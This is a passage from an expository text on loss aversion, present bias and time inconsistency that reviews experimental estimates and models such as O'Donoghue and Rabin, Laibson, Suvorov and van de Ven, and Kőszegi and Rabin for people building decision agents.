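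Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt (2010), in *Intertemporal Tradeoffs for Gains and Losses*, avoided the problem by first measuring the utility curve in a way that doesn't depend on discounting. Students chose between two combinations. One was an even chance of €2,000 now, with nothing in a year. The other was an even chance of €500 now, plus a sum in a year that the experimenters adjusted until the student was indifferent. The median sum was €570. The experimenters then added each student's sum to the first combination and looked for the larger sum in the other that restored indifference. Because neither the delay nor the difference between the two gambles had changed, the increase from the first sum to the larger one had to be worth as much to the student as the increase from nothing to the first sum. After six such steps, the median sum was €3,780.

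Next, they asked what amount now would be as good as the sixth sum after delays of three months to four years. If a student found the third sum now as good as the sixth in four years, D(4) was 3/6, or 0.5. They repeated the whole procedure for losses.

The analysis used 67 of the 70 students sampled in Rotterdam. The choices were hypothetical, so the sums could be this large and students could treat the future payments as safe. Utility was close to linear, with median exponents of 0.91 for gains and 0.96 for losses. Assuming linear utility would have changed the median discount rates little, but it would have changed the rates of individual students a lot.

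Exponential discounting fitted best for 23 of the 67 students on gains and 26 on losses. For most of the others, the best fit was (1 + t)^(−b), which is the generalised hyperbola with a set to 1. The plain hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt), wasn't the best fit for anyone. The median β was 0.99 for both gains and losses. Most students' discount rates fell with delay, but only slightly.

Fitting the plain hyperbola anyway gives a median k of 0.10 a year for gains and 0.05 for losses. The agents in earlier examples, with k = 0.1 a day, were therefore about 365 times as impatient as these students. Loewenstein and Prelec explained the slower discounting of losses by the curvature of the value function, but these students' value curves were nearly straight, so gains and losses need different discount functions. For an agent with both values of k and a λ of 1.7, a loss counts 1.7 times as much as an equal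 gain if both happen today and about 2.0 times as much if both are four years away.

### Money and effort

Present bias seems stronger when people decide about work or consumption than when they decide about money, which they can borrow or save.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, pooled 81 estimates of β from 62 papers. Their average was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, but they found signs that researchers were more likely to report strong present bias. Imai, Rutter and Camerer pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same method, in which participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. They too found that the type of reward explained much of the disagreement between studies, but less of it after they corrected for selective reporting.

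The best-known direct comparison is by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, whose participants were time-inconsistent about effort but not about money. Halevy doubts that the type of reward explains this difference. Participants made their first decisions about effort in the laboratory and their later ones online. In the main version, the first and later decisions also had different chances of being carried out. A follow-up removed the difference in chances, and the first and later decisions then differed significantly only at high interest rates.

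### How many people break their plans?

A β below 1 predicts that people will change their minds in one particular direction. Testing this requires asking the same people twice, as Halevy did with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students already met every week, so they didn't need to make an extra trip to collect a later payment. They filled in the two lists in week 0, then the second list again four weeks later, when its earlier payment was immediate. In a smaller version that ran over five weeks, Halevy didn't tell students in advance that they would choose again.

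In the main experiment, 48% of the 117 students were time-consistent in the strict sense of giving exactly the same answer both times, as were 42% of the 59 in the smaller one. Each list moved in steps of $1, so a student who was indifferent on one row could easily switch a row later the next time. Allowing for this raises the shares to 60% and 56%. Halevy's claim that at least half were time-consistent depends on this allowance.

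With or without the allowance, only three of the rest in the main experiment and five in the smaller one behaved like a standard present-biased agent, which is impatient about the present on both occasions and patient about the future. About one in five students was stationary, answering both lists the same way in week 0, but then changed plans by becoming more or less patient. Many of those who changed their minds may simply have needed cash. Of the 25 students in the main experiment who chose every immediate payment on a list, only four were equally impatient on both occasions.

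Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, found much the same in rural Nigeria, with richer data on people's finances. Each of 240 adults from farming households divided ten vouchers between a date two months away and one three months away. After a break, they did the same for the next day and a month later. Interviewers returned two months later, just before the first of the distant dates, and let them change their first division. The stakes were high, up to about three days' wages.

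Of these participants, 37.1% made the same division all three times and 43.8% were time-inconsistent. Only 10.4% failed both stationarity and time consistency in the direction that present bias predicts. Among people who had little access to credit and had lost more than 80% of their wealth between the two visits, 47% moved vouchers to the earlier date even though they had shown no present bias on the first visit. Among everyone else, 18% did. A builder who set β from the second visit alone would therefore be measuring hardship as well as impatience. (The earliest payment arrived the next day, so the experiment could have missed a preference for money on the spot.)

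### Gains, losses, risk and delay in one experiment

Combining a λ from one experiment with a β from another assumes that the two don't interact. *Intertemporal Prospect Theory* (Weber and Lampe, 2021) estimated all the parameters together, using people from a sample representative of the Dutch population. Each of 48 tasks offered a lottery with uncertain payments today, in three months and in six months, and participants judged what sure amount, paid on all three dates, would be just as good. A quarter of the participants had a chance of receiving real money, and their choices didn't differ from the others'.

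Weber and Lampe found a λ close to 1 and a nearly linear value function, but considerable probability weighting. One of their fits has β = 0.884 and almost no discounting after that, although exponential discounting predicted choices just as well. The data cover only three dates, so they reveal little about the shape of the discount function.

Weber and Lampe mainly asked whether people weight probabilities before or after discounting. Two earlier laboratory studies had disagreed. One method weights the probabilities separately for each date and then discounts. The other works out the discounted value of each possible sequence of payments, then weights the probabilities of the sequences. Weber and Lampe set the parameters with 36 lotteries on which the methods agree, and used 12 others to see which method predicted better. Discounting first did better with every combination of functions they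 tried.

This result doesn't fully support the discount-first agent of the previous section, because in both methods the value function applies to each payment separately, as it does for a value-first agent, and only the probability weights move. Weber and Lampe also tried the discount-first order, applying the value function to the discounted total, and it predicted equally well. With λ near 1 and a nearly linear value function, the two orders give almost the same answers, so this sample couldn't have shown which one a strongly loss-averse person uses.

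The analysis included only 100 of the 378 people who finished. It excluded those who answered very fast or reported poor attention or understanding. The comparison of methods gives the same result when everyone is included.

### Tastes or mistakes

Some of these patterns may be mistakes in arithmetic. Ryan Oprea tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). He described a lottery as 100 boxes of money, one of which the participant would receive at random, and compared it with a riskless version that paid the average of all the boxes. Anyone who calculated the average correctly should have valued the riskless version at that amount. Yet participants' answers showed apparent probability weighting and loss aversion for the riskless version too, often as strongly as for real lotteries. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea ran a similar test for delay,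 using rewards that shrank by a fixed percentage at each of several steps but were paid immediately. The answers still resembled hyperbolic discounting.

In a published comment, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reply that most of Oprea's participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who got them all right, typical valuations of the riskless boxes were close to the average, while valuations of the lotteries still showed the usual pattern. On this reading, Oprea's result comes mostly from people who mistook the riskless boxes for lotteries.

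In their surveys, Chapman and colleagues found loss aversion more often in people with high cognitive ability, which also counts against confusion as its main source. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why present bias would be stronger for effort than for money, since the arithmetic is the same, but it could explain part of the curve in people's answers at long delays. A model meant to predict people should include such errors, but there is no reason to copy them into an agent meant to act well on someone's behalf, since a program can do the arithmetic.

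### Values a builder can defend

The ranges below are for an agent meant to choose roughly as people do. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and no single study supports all of them.

| Parameter | Range | Choosing within it |
|---|---|---|
| λ, money | 1 to 2 | About 1.7 for a typical participant in past experiments; nearer 1 for small stakes or the general public |
| β, money | 0.8 to 1 | Nearer 1 if payments are certain and the person isn't short of cash |
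| β, effort and consumption | 0.65 to 0.9 | Less certain, because fewer studies measure it |
| k per year, large sums | 0.05 to 0.10 | Lower end for losses, upper end for gains |

None of these values should be used in a setting with a very different range of gains and losses, because changing the range alone can lower λ from 1.5 to below 1. The value of k applies to thousands of euros over months and years, and people discount smaller amounts faster. An estimate of β from choices about money poorly predicts how someone will put off work. The estimate of λ should be used with the value function and probability weights from the same fit. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) pool 812 estimates from 166 papers. They find the diminishing sensitivity that prospect theory describes, but the results vary systematically with how researchers ask the questions.

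Averages are also risky for an agent that acts for one person. About half of Americans aren't loss averse and about half of Halevy's students kept their plans, so an agent with λ = 1.7 and β = 0.8 could be wrong about both habits in its user. How fast a person's impatience falls for gains may not even predict how fast it falls for losses. The correlation between the two was only 0.05 among Abdellaoui and colleagues' students. The agent should ask its user to fill in the choice lists, with equal ranges of gains and losses, and ask again a few weeks later.

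## Deciding how the agent acts when its preferences will change

Once a builder has chosen a formula and its parameters, they can rank the agent's plans on any date. If the rankings from different dates agree, they determine what the agent does, because it can pick the best plan on the first day and follow it. If the rankings disagree, the agent is time-inconsistent, and the builder has to decide which ranking it acts on and what it should expect itself to do later, because the formula doesn't determine either.

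Economists mostly choose between three solutions, all of which go back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s.

- A committed agent finds the best plan on the first day and binds itself to it. It acts like the agent whose clock never restarts.
- A naive agent also picks the plan that looks best today, but it can't bind itself and wrongly expects to follow through. It picks again on every later date.
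- A sophisticated agent can't bind itself either, but it correctly predicts what it will do later and chooses today's action with that in mind.

### One report, four Saturdays

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) imagine someone who has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it, so only the value of the missed film matters to the choice. The person has a present bias of β = 0.5 and no other discounting.

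An exponential agent, with β = 1, writes the report on the first Saturday, when it costs least.

The naive agent compares a cost of 3 today with a cost of 5 next week, which it discounts to 2.5. It goes to the film and plans to write the report next Saturday. That Saturday, it compares 5 with 4 (half of 8) and waits again. On the third Saturday, it compares 8 with 6.5 and waits again. It writes the report on the last Saturday and misses the best film.

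The sophisticated agent works backwards. On the third Saturday, it would compare a cost of 8 for writing the report then with 6.5 for waiting, and it would wait. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore mean missing the film worth 13, which it counts as 6.5, so it would rather write the report at a cost of 5. Because it foresees this on the first Saturday, it can see the first film without risking a longer delay. An agent that could commit on the first Saturday would choose the same date, because it would count the four costs as 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5.

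Foresight can also do harm. Suppose the person instead has a ticket for one film, so that the values 3, 5, 8 and 13 are immediate pleasures. The sophisticated agent knows it would give in on the third Saturday, because 8 now is worth more than half of 13. It therefore knows it would take 5 on the second Saturday over half of 8. So on the first Saturday it takes 3 over half of 5 and sees the worst film. The naive agent waits until the third Saturday because it believes it will wait for the best film.

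In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Writing it on those days brings later rewards of 12, 18 and 18 and immediate costs of 3, 8 and 13, respectively. The sophisticated agent writes it on Friday, earlier than the exponential agent would, because it knows that on Saturday it would put the work off until Sunday.

| Problem | Exponential | Committed | Naive | Sophisticated |
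|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 1st Saturday | 2nd Saturday | 4th Saturday | 2nd Saturday |
| Film | 4th Saturday | 4th Saturday | 3rd Saturday | 1st Saturday |
| Paper | Saturday | Saturday | Sunday | Friday |

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in problems like these the sophisticated agent never acts later than the naive one. Whether that is good depends on whether the costs or the rewards are immediate. When costs are immediate, even a β very close to 1 can seriously harm a naive agent, because each short delay leads to another, but the sophisticated agent is the one at risk when rewards are immediate.

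An agent may also know about its bias but underestimate it. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, returns to the report with β still at 0.5, but has the agent expect a milder bias in future. If it expects a β of 0.625 or more, it writes the report on the last Saturday. If it expects 0.62, it writes on the first, because it wrongly predicts that it would otherwise wait until the third. If it expects less than about 0.615, it writes on the second, like a fully sophisticated agent. For any given task, a small enough error makes no difference. But however small the error, Sarver can construct a task on which it leads to a large loss.

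Foresight also doesn't always make an agent save more. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated agents save the same share of their wealth if utility is logarithmic. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2021) extends this result to power utility functions. For any discount function, the sophisticated agent saves at least as much as the naive one if utility is more curved than a logarithm, and no more than the naive one if utility is less curved. An agent that expects to misspend its savings has less reason to save, but it also expects to be needier later, which gives it more reason to save. The curvature determines which effect is stronger.

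### A game between successive selves

The sophisticated agent reasons backward, treating itself on each date as a separate player, or "self", with its own ranking of outcomes and control over one action. A plan is a subgame perfect equilibrium if no self can do better by changing only its own action, even in situations that the plan never reaches. For example, the sophisticated agent finishes its report on the second Saturday only because of what it would do if the report were still unfinished on the third. If there is a last date and a rule for breaking ties, working backward gives exactly one such plan.

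A small change to a distant deadline can change what the agent does today. Suppose the cost of a task rises by half every week and β is 0.5. The agent would rather wait one week than act now, but would rather act now than wait two weeks. Its weekly selves therefore alternate between acting and waiting, counting back from the deadline. In Sarver's version of this problem, the agent acts in the first week if the number of weeks is odd and in the second if it is even, so moving the deadline from 50 weeks away to 51 changes whether it acts today.

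Without a last date, there may be several equilibria. Suppose a chore lowers the agent's utility by 6 on the day the agent does it, and each day of waiting lowers it by 2.5. Again β is 0.5 and there is no other discounting. Viewed from today, the total reduction is 6 if the agent does the chore today, 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 if it does it tomorrow, and 2.5 + 1.25 + 3 = 6.75 if it does it the day after. The agent therefore waits if it expects to act tomorrow, but acts today if it expects to wait tomorrow and act the day after. "Act on odd days" and "act on even days" are both equilibria, and we can't tell from the agent's preferences which one it will follow.

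Sarver describes how an agent could believe every day that it is in the equilibrium where it does the chore tomorrow. Each day's belief corresponds to an equilibrium, yet the agent never does the chore. A program that solves the game afresh every morning could put off the chore forever in the same way, so its builder should make it store one equilibrium and follow it.

Many programs use a rule that depends on the current situation and not on the date. For the chore, such a rule can be an equilibrium only if it involves chance. "Always act" fails because each self would rather leave the chore until tomorrow, and "never act" fails because the daily costs go on forever. Acting with probability 5/7 each day is an equilibrium. If the agent waits today, it expects a total cost of 7 from tomorrow onwards, which it discounts to 3.5. Adding today's 2.5 gives 6, the same as the cost of acting now.

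In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, prove that an equilibrium exists if the agent can randomise, provided there are finitely many states, the discount function keeps total reward finite, and some technical conditions hold. If the agent cannot randomise, there may be no equilibrium. An agent that discounts exponentially never needs to randomise, because some fixed deterministic rule always does as well.

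A builder could avoid all this by committing the agent to its first plan. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, prefer the sophisticated solution for an agent that learns while acting on someone's behalf. They want the agent's plan to stay open to revision because a committed plan can serve it badly if events turn out differently from what it expected. That is a good reason not to commit to a fixed list of actions, but a weaker objection to a plan that specifies what to do in every contingency, because only contingencies the builder left out can make that plan obsolete.

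### Broken plans without any discounting

Probability weighting can make the agent abandon its plans even if it doesn't care when things happen. For example, a casino might let the agent bet $1 on a fair coin flip as many times as it likes. The agent uses the 1992 value function and decision weights, and measures gains and losses relative to the money it brought in.

A single flip doesn't appeal to it. But it can plan to leave as soon as it is $1 down and otherwise to play until it is $99 up. In a fair game this plan succeeds one time in a hundred. The 1% chance gets a weight of 5.5% and the 99% chance gets 94.5%, so the plan is worth

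0.055 × 99^0.88 − 0.945 × 2.25 ≈ +1.0

and the agent goes in.

Half the time, the naive agent loses the first flip. Its plan was to leave at this point, which is worth −2.25, but a new plan to leave at $2 down or $98 up is worth about −0.8, so it stays. If it reaches $99, leaving is worth 57.0, while risking $1 of its winnings for a 1% chance of another $99 is worth 59.2. At every level of winnings or losses, the agent values a plan of this kind more than leaving, so it plays until its money runs out or the casino closes.

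In *Until the Bitter End* (2015), Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack proved that this doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Under the usual versions of prospect theory, a naive agent that can gamble for as long as it likes never stops, because at any level of wealth it can find a small gamble with a rare, large prize that it prefers to stopping.

When time is short, the agent departs from its plan in a different way. In *A Model of Casino Gambling* (2012), Nicholas Barberis limits the agent to five even bets of a fixed size. For many parameter values, it enters planning to continue while winning and leave if it loses, but then leaves when it is winning and continues when it is losing. By the last round it has no rare prize left to aim for, so its choice depends on diminishing sensitivity. Under the 1992 formula, an agent that is $40 up values leaving at 25.7 and one more $10 flip at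 24.7, so it leaves. An agent that is $40 down values leaving at −57.8 and the flip at −56.4, so it plays. Barberis's sophisticated agent foresees this and usually stays out of the casino, while an agent that can commit to its plan enters and follows it.

Loss aversion doesn't cause time inconsistency in the casino, though Lesmana and Pun list it as a source alongside probability weighting. If the agent used true probabilities and the same fixed reference point, it would keep its plans whatever its λ. Groneck and colleagues find a similar division in saving for old age. An agent that discounts exponentially keeps its plans if it uses ordinary survival probabilities, but typically doesn't if its beliefs about survival don't add up as probabilities should.

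### Paying to change one's mind

A dealer can sometimes profit when an agent abandons its plans. Until day 20, the hyperbolic agent described earlier prefers 150 on day 40 to 100 on day 30, but afterwards it prefers the 100. Suppose it starts with a promise of the 100.

On day 0, the promised 100 is worth 25 to the agent and the 150 is worth 30, so a naive agent will pay a fee of 4 to exchange the first promise for the second. On day 30, the 150 is worth only 75 to the agent, so it accepts when the dealer offers to exchange it for an immediate 100 for a fee of 20. The agent now has the 100 it was first promised, but has paid 24 in fees. The dealer can't repeat this with the same promises, because the preference reverses only once, but a naive agent would make the same trades again with new ones.

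A sophisticated agent refuses to pay the first fee because it foresees that it will swap back on day 30, so the 4 would buy nothing. It keeps the 100 and pays no fees.

If the dealer offers an irreversible exchange, the sophisticated agent will pay anything up to 5, because this time it will get the 150. A naive agent sees no reason to pay extra to make the exchange binding, because it already expects to wait. Someone who saw only the first fee couldn't tell whether the dealer was exploiting the agent or selling it something useful.

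Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works through a case in which the agent can divide its consumption freely. The agent has 3, 2 and 1 units for three days, logarithmic utility and β = 0.5. On day 1, a monopolist offers a naive agent 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 in exchange, which the agent values equally. On day 2, the monopolist offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining two days, which the agent values the same as the 1.46 and 1.46 it now holds. The agent ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less on every day than it started with. Laibson notes that this can't happen to a sophisticated agent.

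Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, says instead that foresight makes no difference. In his example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she counts a unit on Thursday as 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she counts it as only 0.2. On Monday she accepts an offer to give up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday, which she counts as 24. On Tuesday she gives up 40 on Thursday, which she now counts as 8, for 10 more on Wednesday. She is left with 50 on each day.

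Suppose Alice foresees both offers. On Monday she knows she will accept Tuesday's offer whatever she does now. If she refuses Monday's offer, she will end up with 70 and 20, which is worth 86 to her on Monday. If she accepts, she will end up with 50 and 50, which is worth 90. So she accepts, and still finishes with less on both days than if she had refused both offers.

Ahmed and Laibson are each right about their own example, because foresight alone protects an agent only if its later selves would want to keep its original holdings. Laibson's agent starts with twice as much for day 2 as for day 3, which is the ratio it will want on day 2, so if it refuses the first trade, the monopolist has nothing to sell it later. Alice starts with a division that she will want to change on Tuesday, so she would also need some way to rule out Tuesday's trade in advance.

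### Does exploitability show irrationality?

Ahmed treats exploitability as a reason to call an agent's preferences irrational, because the agent ends up with less of something it cares about. He argues against Derek Parfit's view that people may reasonably care less about their distant future because they will have fewer psychological connections to their future self. If memories fade quickly and character traits slowly, the overall connection weakens at a falling rate, so anyone who discounts the future at that rate fails stationarity. If their preferences are also time invariant, they are exploitable. Ahmed grants that someone who grew steadily more patient would avoid exploitation, but asks why a person's age should affect how much they care about next week. A committed agent can answer that it waits because of a decision it made, not because of its age.

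Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, credits Strotz's theorem and the threat of exploitation with turning exponential discounting from Samuelson's convenient assumption into a supposed requirement of reason. The argument from exploitation also needs time invariance, for which he finds support in the idea that a mere date shouldn't affect what one values. He considers this idea, combined with the threat of exploitation, the best case for exponential discounting.

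Callender rejects the case for exponential discounting and holds that other forms of discounting are often rational. He also notes that the exponential standard is weak, since an agent can meet it while caring only about the moment and following a plan that leads to certain ruin. The premise about dates is especially doubtful for a loss-averse agent whose reference point moves, because that agent can have a non-arbitrary reason to treat the same choice differently on two days.

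Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can rationally be biased towards the near future. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* distinguishes those who reject any such bias, those who allow it only if it is time-consistent, and those who allow it even if it isn't. The paper argues that the second position is unstable, so anyone who permits the bias at all should also permit the inconsistent kind.

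Economists have questioned how often exploitation would happen. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. Rival dealers bid the profit away. In Laibson's three-day example, competition leaves the naive agent with the 3, 2 and 1 it began with. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for agents that misjudge their own future behaviour. Whether an agent can be exploited therefore depends on competition between dealers as well as on its preferences.

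Laibson and Yariv's theorem assumes that utility is time-separable, meaning that the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on another day's. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent whose reference point follows its past consumption. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers a different condition that also protects consumers in a market, but says that consumers with changing tastes are generally open to a money pump.

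Competition doesn't prevent every kind of harm either. Laibson gives a sophisticated agent 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days and lets it trade at fair prices. The agent ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The day-1 self dislikes how little is left for day 3, but it can't stop the day-2 self from spending. All three selves would have preferred the original division, even though no dealer profited.

Two people who want different things can often reach a deal, but this is harder for an agent's earlier and later selves, even if their disagreement is no more irrational. A deal needs some way to hold both sides to it. The earlier self has to act first, and when the later self's turn comes, it gains nothing by keeping its side.

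The examples from O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that exploitation is a symptom of this problem, since the agents in them do badly by their own preferences without anyone taking their money. The naive agent writes its report on the last Saturday, although on every Saturday it would rather have written it on the first. The sophisticated agent predicts its own behaviour perfectly but still sees the worst film, when on all four Saturdays it would have preferred to wait for the best one. It has no way to make its later selves wait. A committed agent has one by definition, and other agents may be able to get one by setting themselves a goal.

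## How loss aversion strengthens or weakens self-control

A goal can hold a loss-averse agent to its plan if the goal becomes the agent's reference point, because falling short then counts as a loss. In *Goal Setting as a Self-Regulation Mechanism*, Suvorov and van de Ven (2008) model an agent with both loss aversion and present bias to work out when this happens.

The agent sets a goal at date 0. At date 1 it can do a task at an immediate cost of c, which earns it a reward of v at date 2. The reward is larger than the cost, so at date 0 the agent wants to do the task. At date 1, present bias reduces the value it places on the reward to βv, and an agent without gain-loss utility does the task only if βv is at least c.

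### When a goal holds

If the goal is to do the task, the agent expects to incur c at date 1 and receive v at date 2.

- If it works, everything goes as expected, and the total is −c + βv.
- If it doesn't work, it is spared a cost it had counted on, which is worth ηc, and misses a reward it had counted on, which is worth −βηλv.

The agent works if the first total is at least as large as the second. Collecting the terms gives

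β ≥ (c/v) · (1 + η)/(1 + ηλ)

With c = 1, v = 1.5, η = 1 and λ = 2.25, an agent with the goal works if β is at least 0.41, compared with 0.67 for an agent without gain-loss utility. At β = 0.5, an agent without gain-loss utility skips the task because the discounted benefit of 0.75 is less than the cost of 1. With the goal, working is worth −0.25 and skipping is worth −0.69, so the agent works. The goal doesn't reduce the agent's utility, because an agent that keeps its goal never feels the loss.

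If λ is 1, the last fraction equals 1, so the threshold goes back to 0.67 and the goal makes no difference. With λ = 1.7, the figure for a typical participant in past experiments, the threshold is 0.49.

A goal of doing nothing can sustain itself too. An agent that expects not to work treats the effort as a loss and the reward as a gain, so working is worth −c − ηλc + βv + βηv. This is below zero if β is less than

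(c/v) · (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η)

which is 1.08 in the example. Since β can't be more than 1, the agent refuses the task however patient it is. At β = 1, working is worth −1 − 2.25 + 1.5 + 1.5 = −0.25, so the agent turns down a reward of 1.5 for a cost of 1.

Both goals are therefore personal equilibria for any β between 0.41 and 1. Suvorov and van de Ven assume that the agent picks the goal it prefers at date 0, which is to work. This only helps an agent that hears about the task in advance. An agent surprised by the task at date 1 was expecting to do nothing, so it refuses. If its β is above 0.67, it would have been better off without gain-loss utility.

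The agent in this model is sophisticated and sets only goals it will keep. A naive agent would get some of the same help by accident, because it expects to do the task anyway and that expectation becomes its reference point. But if its β were below 0.41, it would break the goal and suffer a loss it hadn't foreseen.

Suvorov and van de Ven suggest that loss aversion may have evolved because it helps with self-control. In their model it can help, but it also makes the agent refuse worthwhile but unexpected opportunities, so the net effect would depend on how often people face tasks they have planned for.

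### Treats that have to be a bad deal

An agent whose β is slightly too low to meet its goal can sometimes still meet it by promising itself a reward. With β = 0.38 and the other numbers unchanged, working is worth −0.43 and skipping is worth −0.28, so the goal fails. Suppose the agent also plans to buy itself a treat if it works, and the treat is worth 0.6 at once and −0.98 at date 2. At date 1 this adds 0.6 − 0.38 × 0.98 = 0.23 to the value of working, which is enough to make the agent work.

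The agent also has to turn down the treat if it hasn't worked, or the promise gives it no reason to work. An agent that hasn't worked doesn't expect a treat, so the pleasure counts as a gain and the later cost as a loss. The pleasure is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.20 and the cost 0.38 × 0.98 × 3.25 = 1.21, so it declines. If the treat cost much less, the agent would take it even without working. This is why, on Suvorov and van de Ven's account, people reward themselves with things they would normally think too extravagant.

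### Goals that are too rigid

The threat of a loss has no downside only when the agent knows in advance how much effort the task will take. Suppose the task is equally likely to be easy, taking 1 unit of effort, or hard, taking 2, and the agent finds out which just before deciding. Whether the reward is worth 1.5 or 1.9 units of effort, the sensible plan is to work only when the task is easy.

A loss-averse agent doesn't like that plan, because it leaves the agent half expecting to work. The agent then bears a cost it had half expected to avoid when the task is easy, and misses a reward it had half expected to get when the task is hard. There are matching gains, but the losses count 2.25 times as much. The table gives the value of each plan at date 0, leaving out β, which scales them all equally.

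| Plan | Reward 1.5, no gain-loss utility | Reward 1.5, λ = 2.25 | Reward 1.9, no gain-loss utility | Reward 1.9, λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work only if easy | 0.25 | −0.53 | 0.45 | −0.46 |
| Always work | 0 | −0.31 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

With a reward of 1.5, the loss-averse agent never works, even when the task is easy, and it can keep to this goal at any β. With a reward of 1.9, it always works, even when the task takes effort of 2, and it can keep to this goal if β is at least 0.75. Suvorov and van de Ven call these cases underdiligence and overdiligence. A builder who raises λ to strengthen an agent's self-control should expect both, because a higher λ makes more goals sustainable but any flexible goal more painful.

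The model also assumes that the agent can't change its goal after date 0. If the agent could switch to expecting nothing at date 1 without penalty, the goal to work would have no effect.

### Gains and losses from news

In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) model an agent whose expectations can change and who gets gain-loss utility from news, meaning changes in what it expects to consume. Spending more than planned today is good news about today and bad news about the future, and the agent feels both at once. News about the future gets a weight ω between 0 and 1 because it may matter less to the agent than news about the present.

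Suppose an agent has 100 to spend over two periods, earns no interest and doesn't discount. The best plan is 50 and 50, since each extra dollar in a period is worth less than the one before. If the direct value of a dollar is 1, spending one dollar more than planned in period 1 adds 1 + η in value today, and spending one dollar less in period 2 reduces value by 1 + ωηλ. The agent therefore abandons the even split if ω is less than 1/λ, which is 0.44 when λ is 2.25.

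Suppose ω is 0.2 and η is 1. The agent compares 2 with 1.45 and spends more. With logarithmic utility, the most even split it will keep to is about 58 and 42, which is what a quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.725 would choose. In general, a news-driven agent that breaks the even split looks as if it had

β = (1 + ωηλ)/(1 + η)

The agent gets no pleasant surprise from overspending, because it knew it would spend 58. It overspends because in period 0 it takes into account that planning to spend more raises its expectations, but in period 1 it treats those expectations as fixed. Rebecca Stone found this kind of overconsumption in 2005, in a model that gave no weight to news about the future.

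The agent overspends because it gives less weight to news about the future, and loss aversion reduces that overspending. With ω = 0.2 and no loss aversion (λ = 1), the agent would behave as if β were 0.6, and so overspend more than it does at 0.725. With λ at 5 or more, it wouldn't overspend at all.

### Why a certain plan holds and an uncertain one doesn't

If ω is 0.6, the same agent compares a benefit of 2 with a cost of 1 + 0.6 × 2.25 = 2.35. It keeps to the even split because spending more would bring a sure gain now and sure bad news about later, and the bad news weighs more. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a plan like this as a bright line.

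They leave present bias out of the model and say they haven't explored what it would do. In the two-period case it is easy to add. Present bias shrinks the direct value of later consumption from 1 to β, but it doesn't shrink the bad news, which the agent feels immediately. The even split therefore holds if

1 + η ≤ β + ωηλ

With these numbers, the even split holds if β is at least 0.65. Without gain-loss utility, any β below 1 would break it. A certain plan can therefore protect a loss-averse agent from a fairly strong present bias, at least if λ is as high as 2.25. With λ = 1.7, the same protection requires a β of at least 0.98.

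The protection mostly disappears when the agent doesn't know its wealth in advance. Suppose it learns in period 1 how much it has, and had planned to spend more in both periods the richer it turned out to be. Let F be the chance that it would have had less than it does. An extra dollar of spending today is then partly a gain, compared with the poorer outcomes, and partly a smaller loss, compared with the richer ones. Its gain-loss value is

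g = Fη + (1 − F)ηλ

A dollar less later has the same mix of effects, weighted by ω. The agent now compares 1 + g with 1 + ωg and overspends if ω is less than 1.

If ω is 0.6 and the agent finds it has 100, the median outcome, then g is 1.625 and it compares 2.625 with 1.975. With logarithmic utility, it spends about 57 now and 43 later. If it had known all along that it would have 100, it would have split the money evenly. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that theories of hyperbolic discounting don't predict this effect of uncertainty. They think it may explain why people make rigid budgets even when flexibility would be useful.

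The agent saves more when uncertainty about its wealth lasts until period 2. It expects to be disappointed if wealth turns out to be low, and the same shortfall hurts less when it has more to spend. Suppose wealth will be either 90 or 110, ω is high enough to rule out overspending, and utility is logarithmic. An agent without gain-loss utility saves about 1 more than it would with a certain 100, while an agent with gain-loss utility and λ = 2.25 saves about 3.6 more. If the possible outcomes are 95 and 105 instead, the extra saving falls to about 0.25 and 1.7, respectively. Loss aversion therefore has a much larger effect than the ordinary precautionary motive when risks are small.

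### Telling this agent from a hyperbolic one

*Expectations-Based Reference-Dependent Life-Cycle Consumption* (Pagel 2013) applies the news model to a full working life, with income that varies unpredictably until retirement. In this setting, an agent who overspends because of present bias behaves differently in several ways from one who overspends to get good news.

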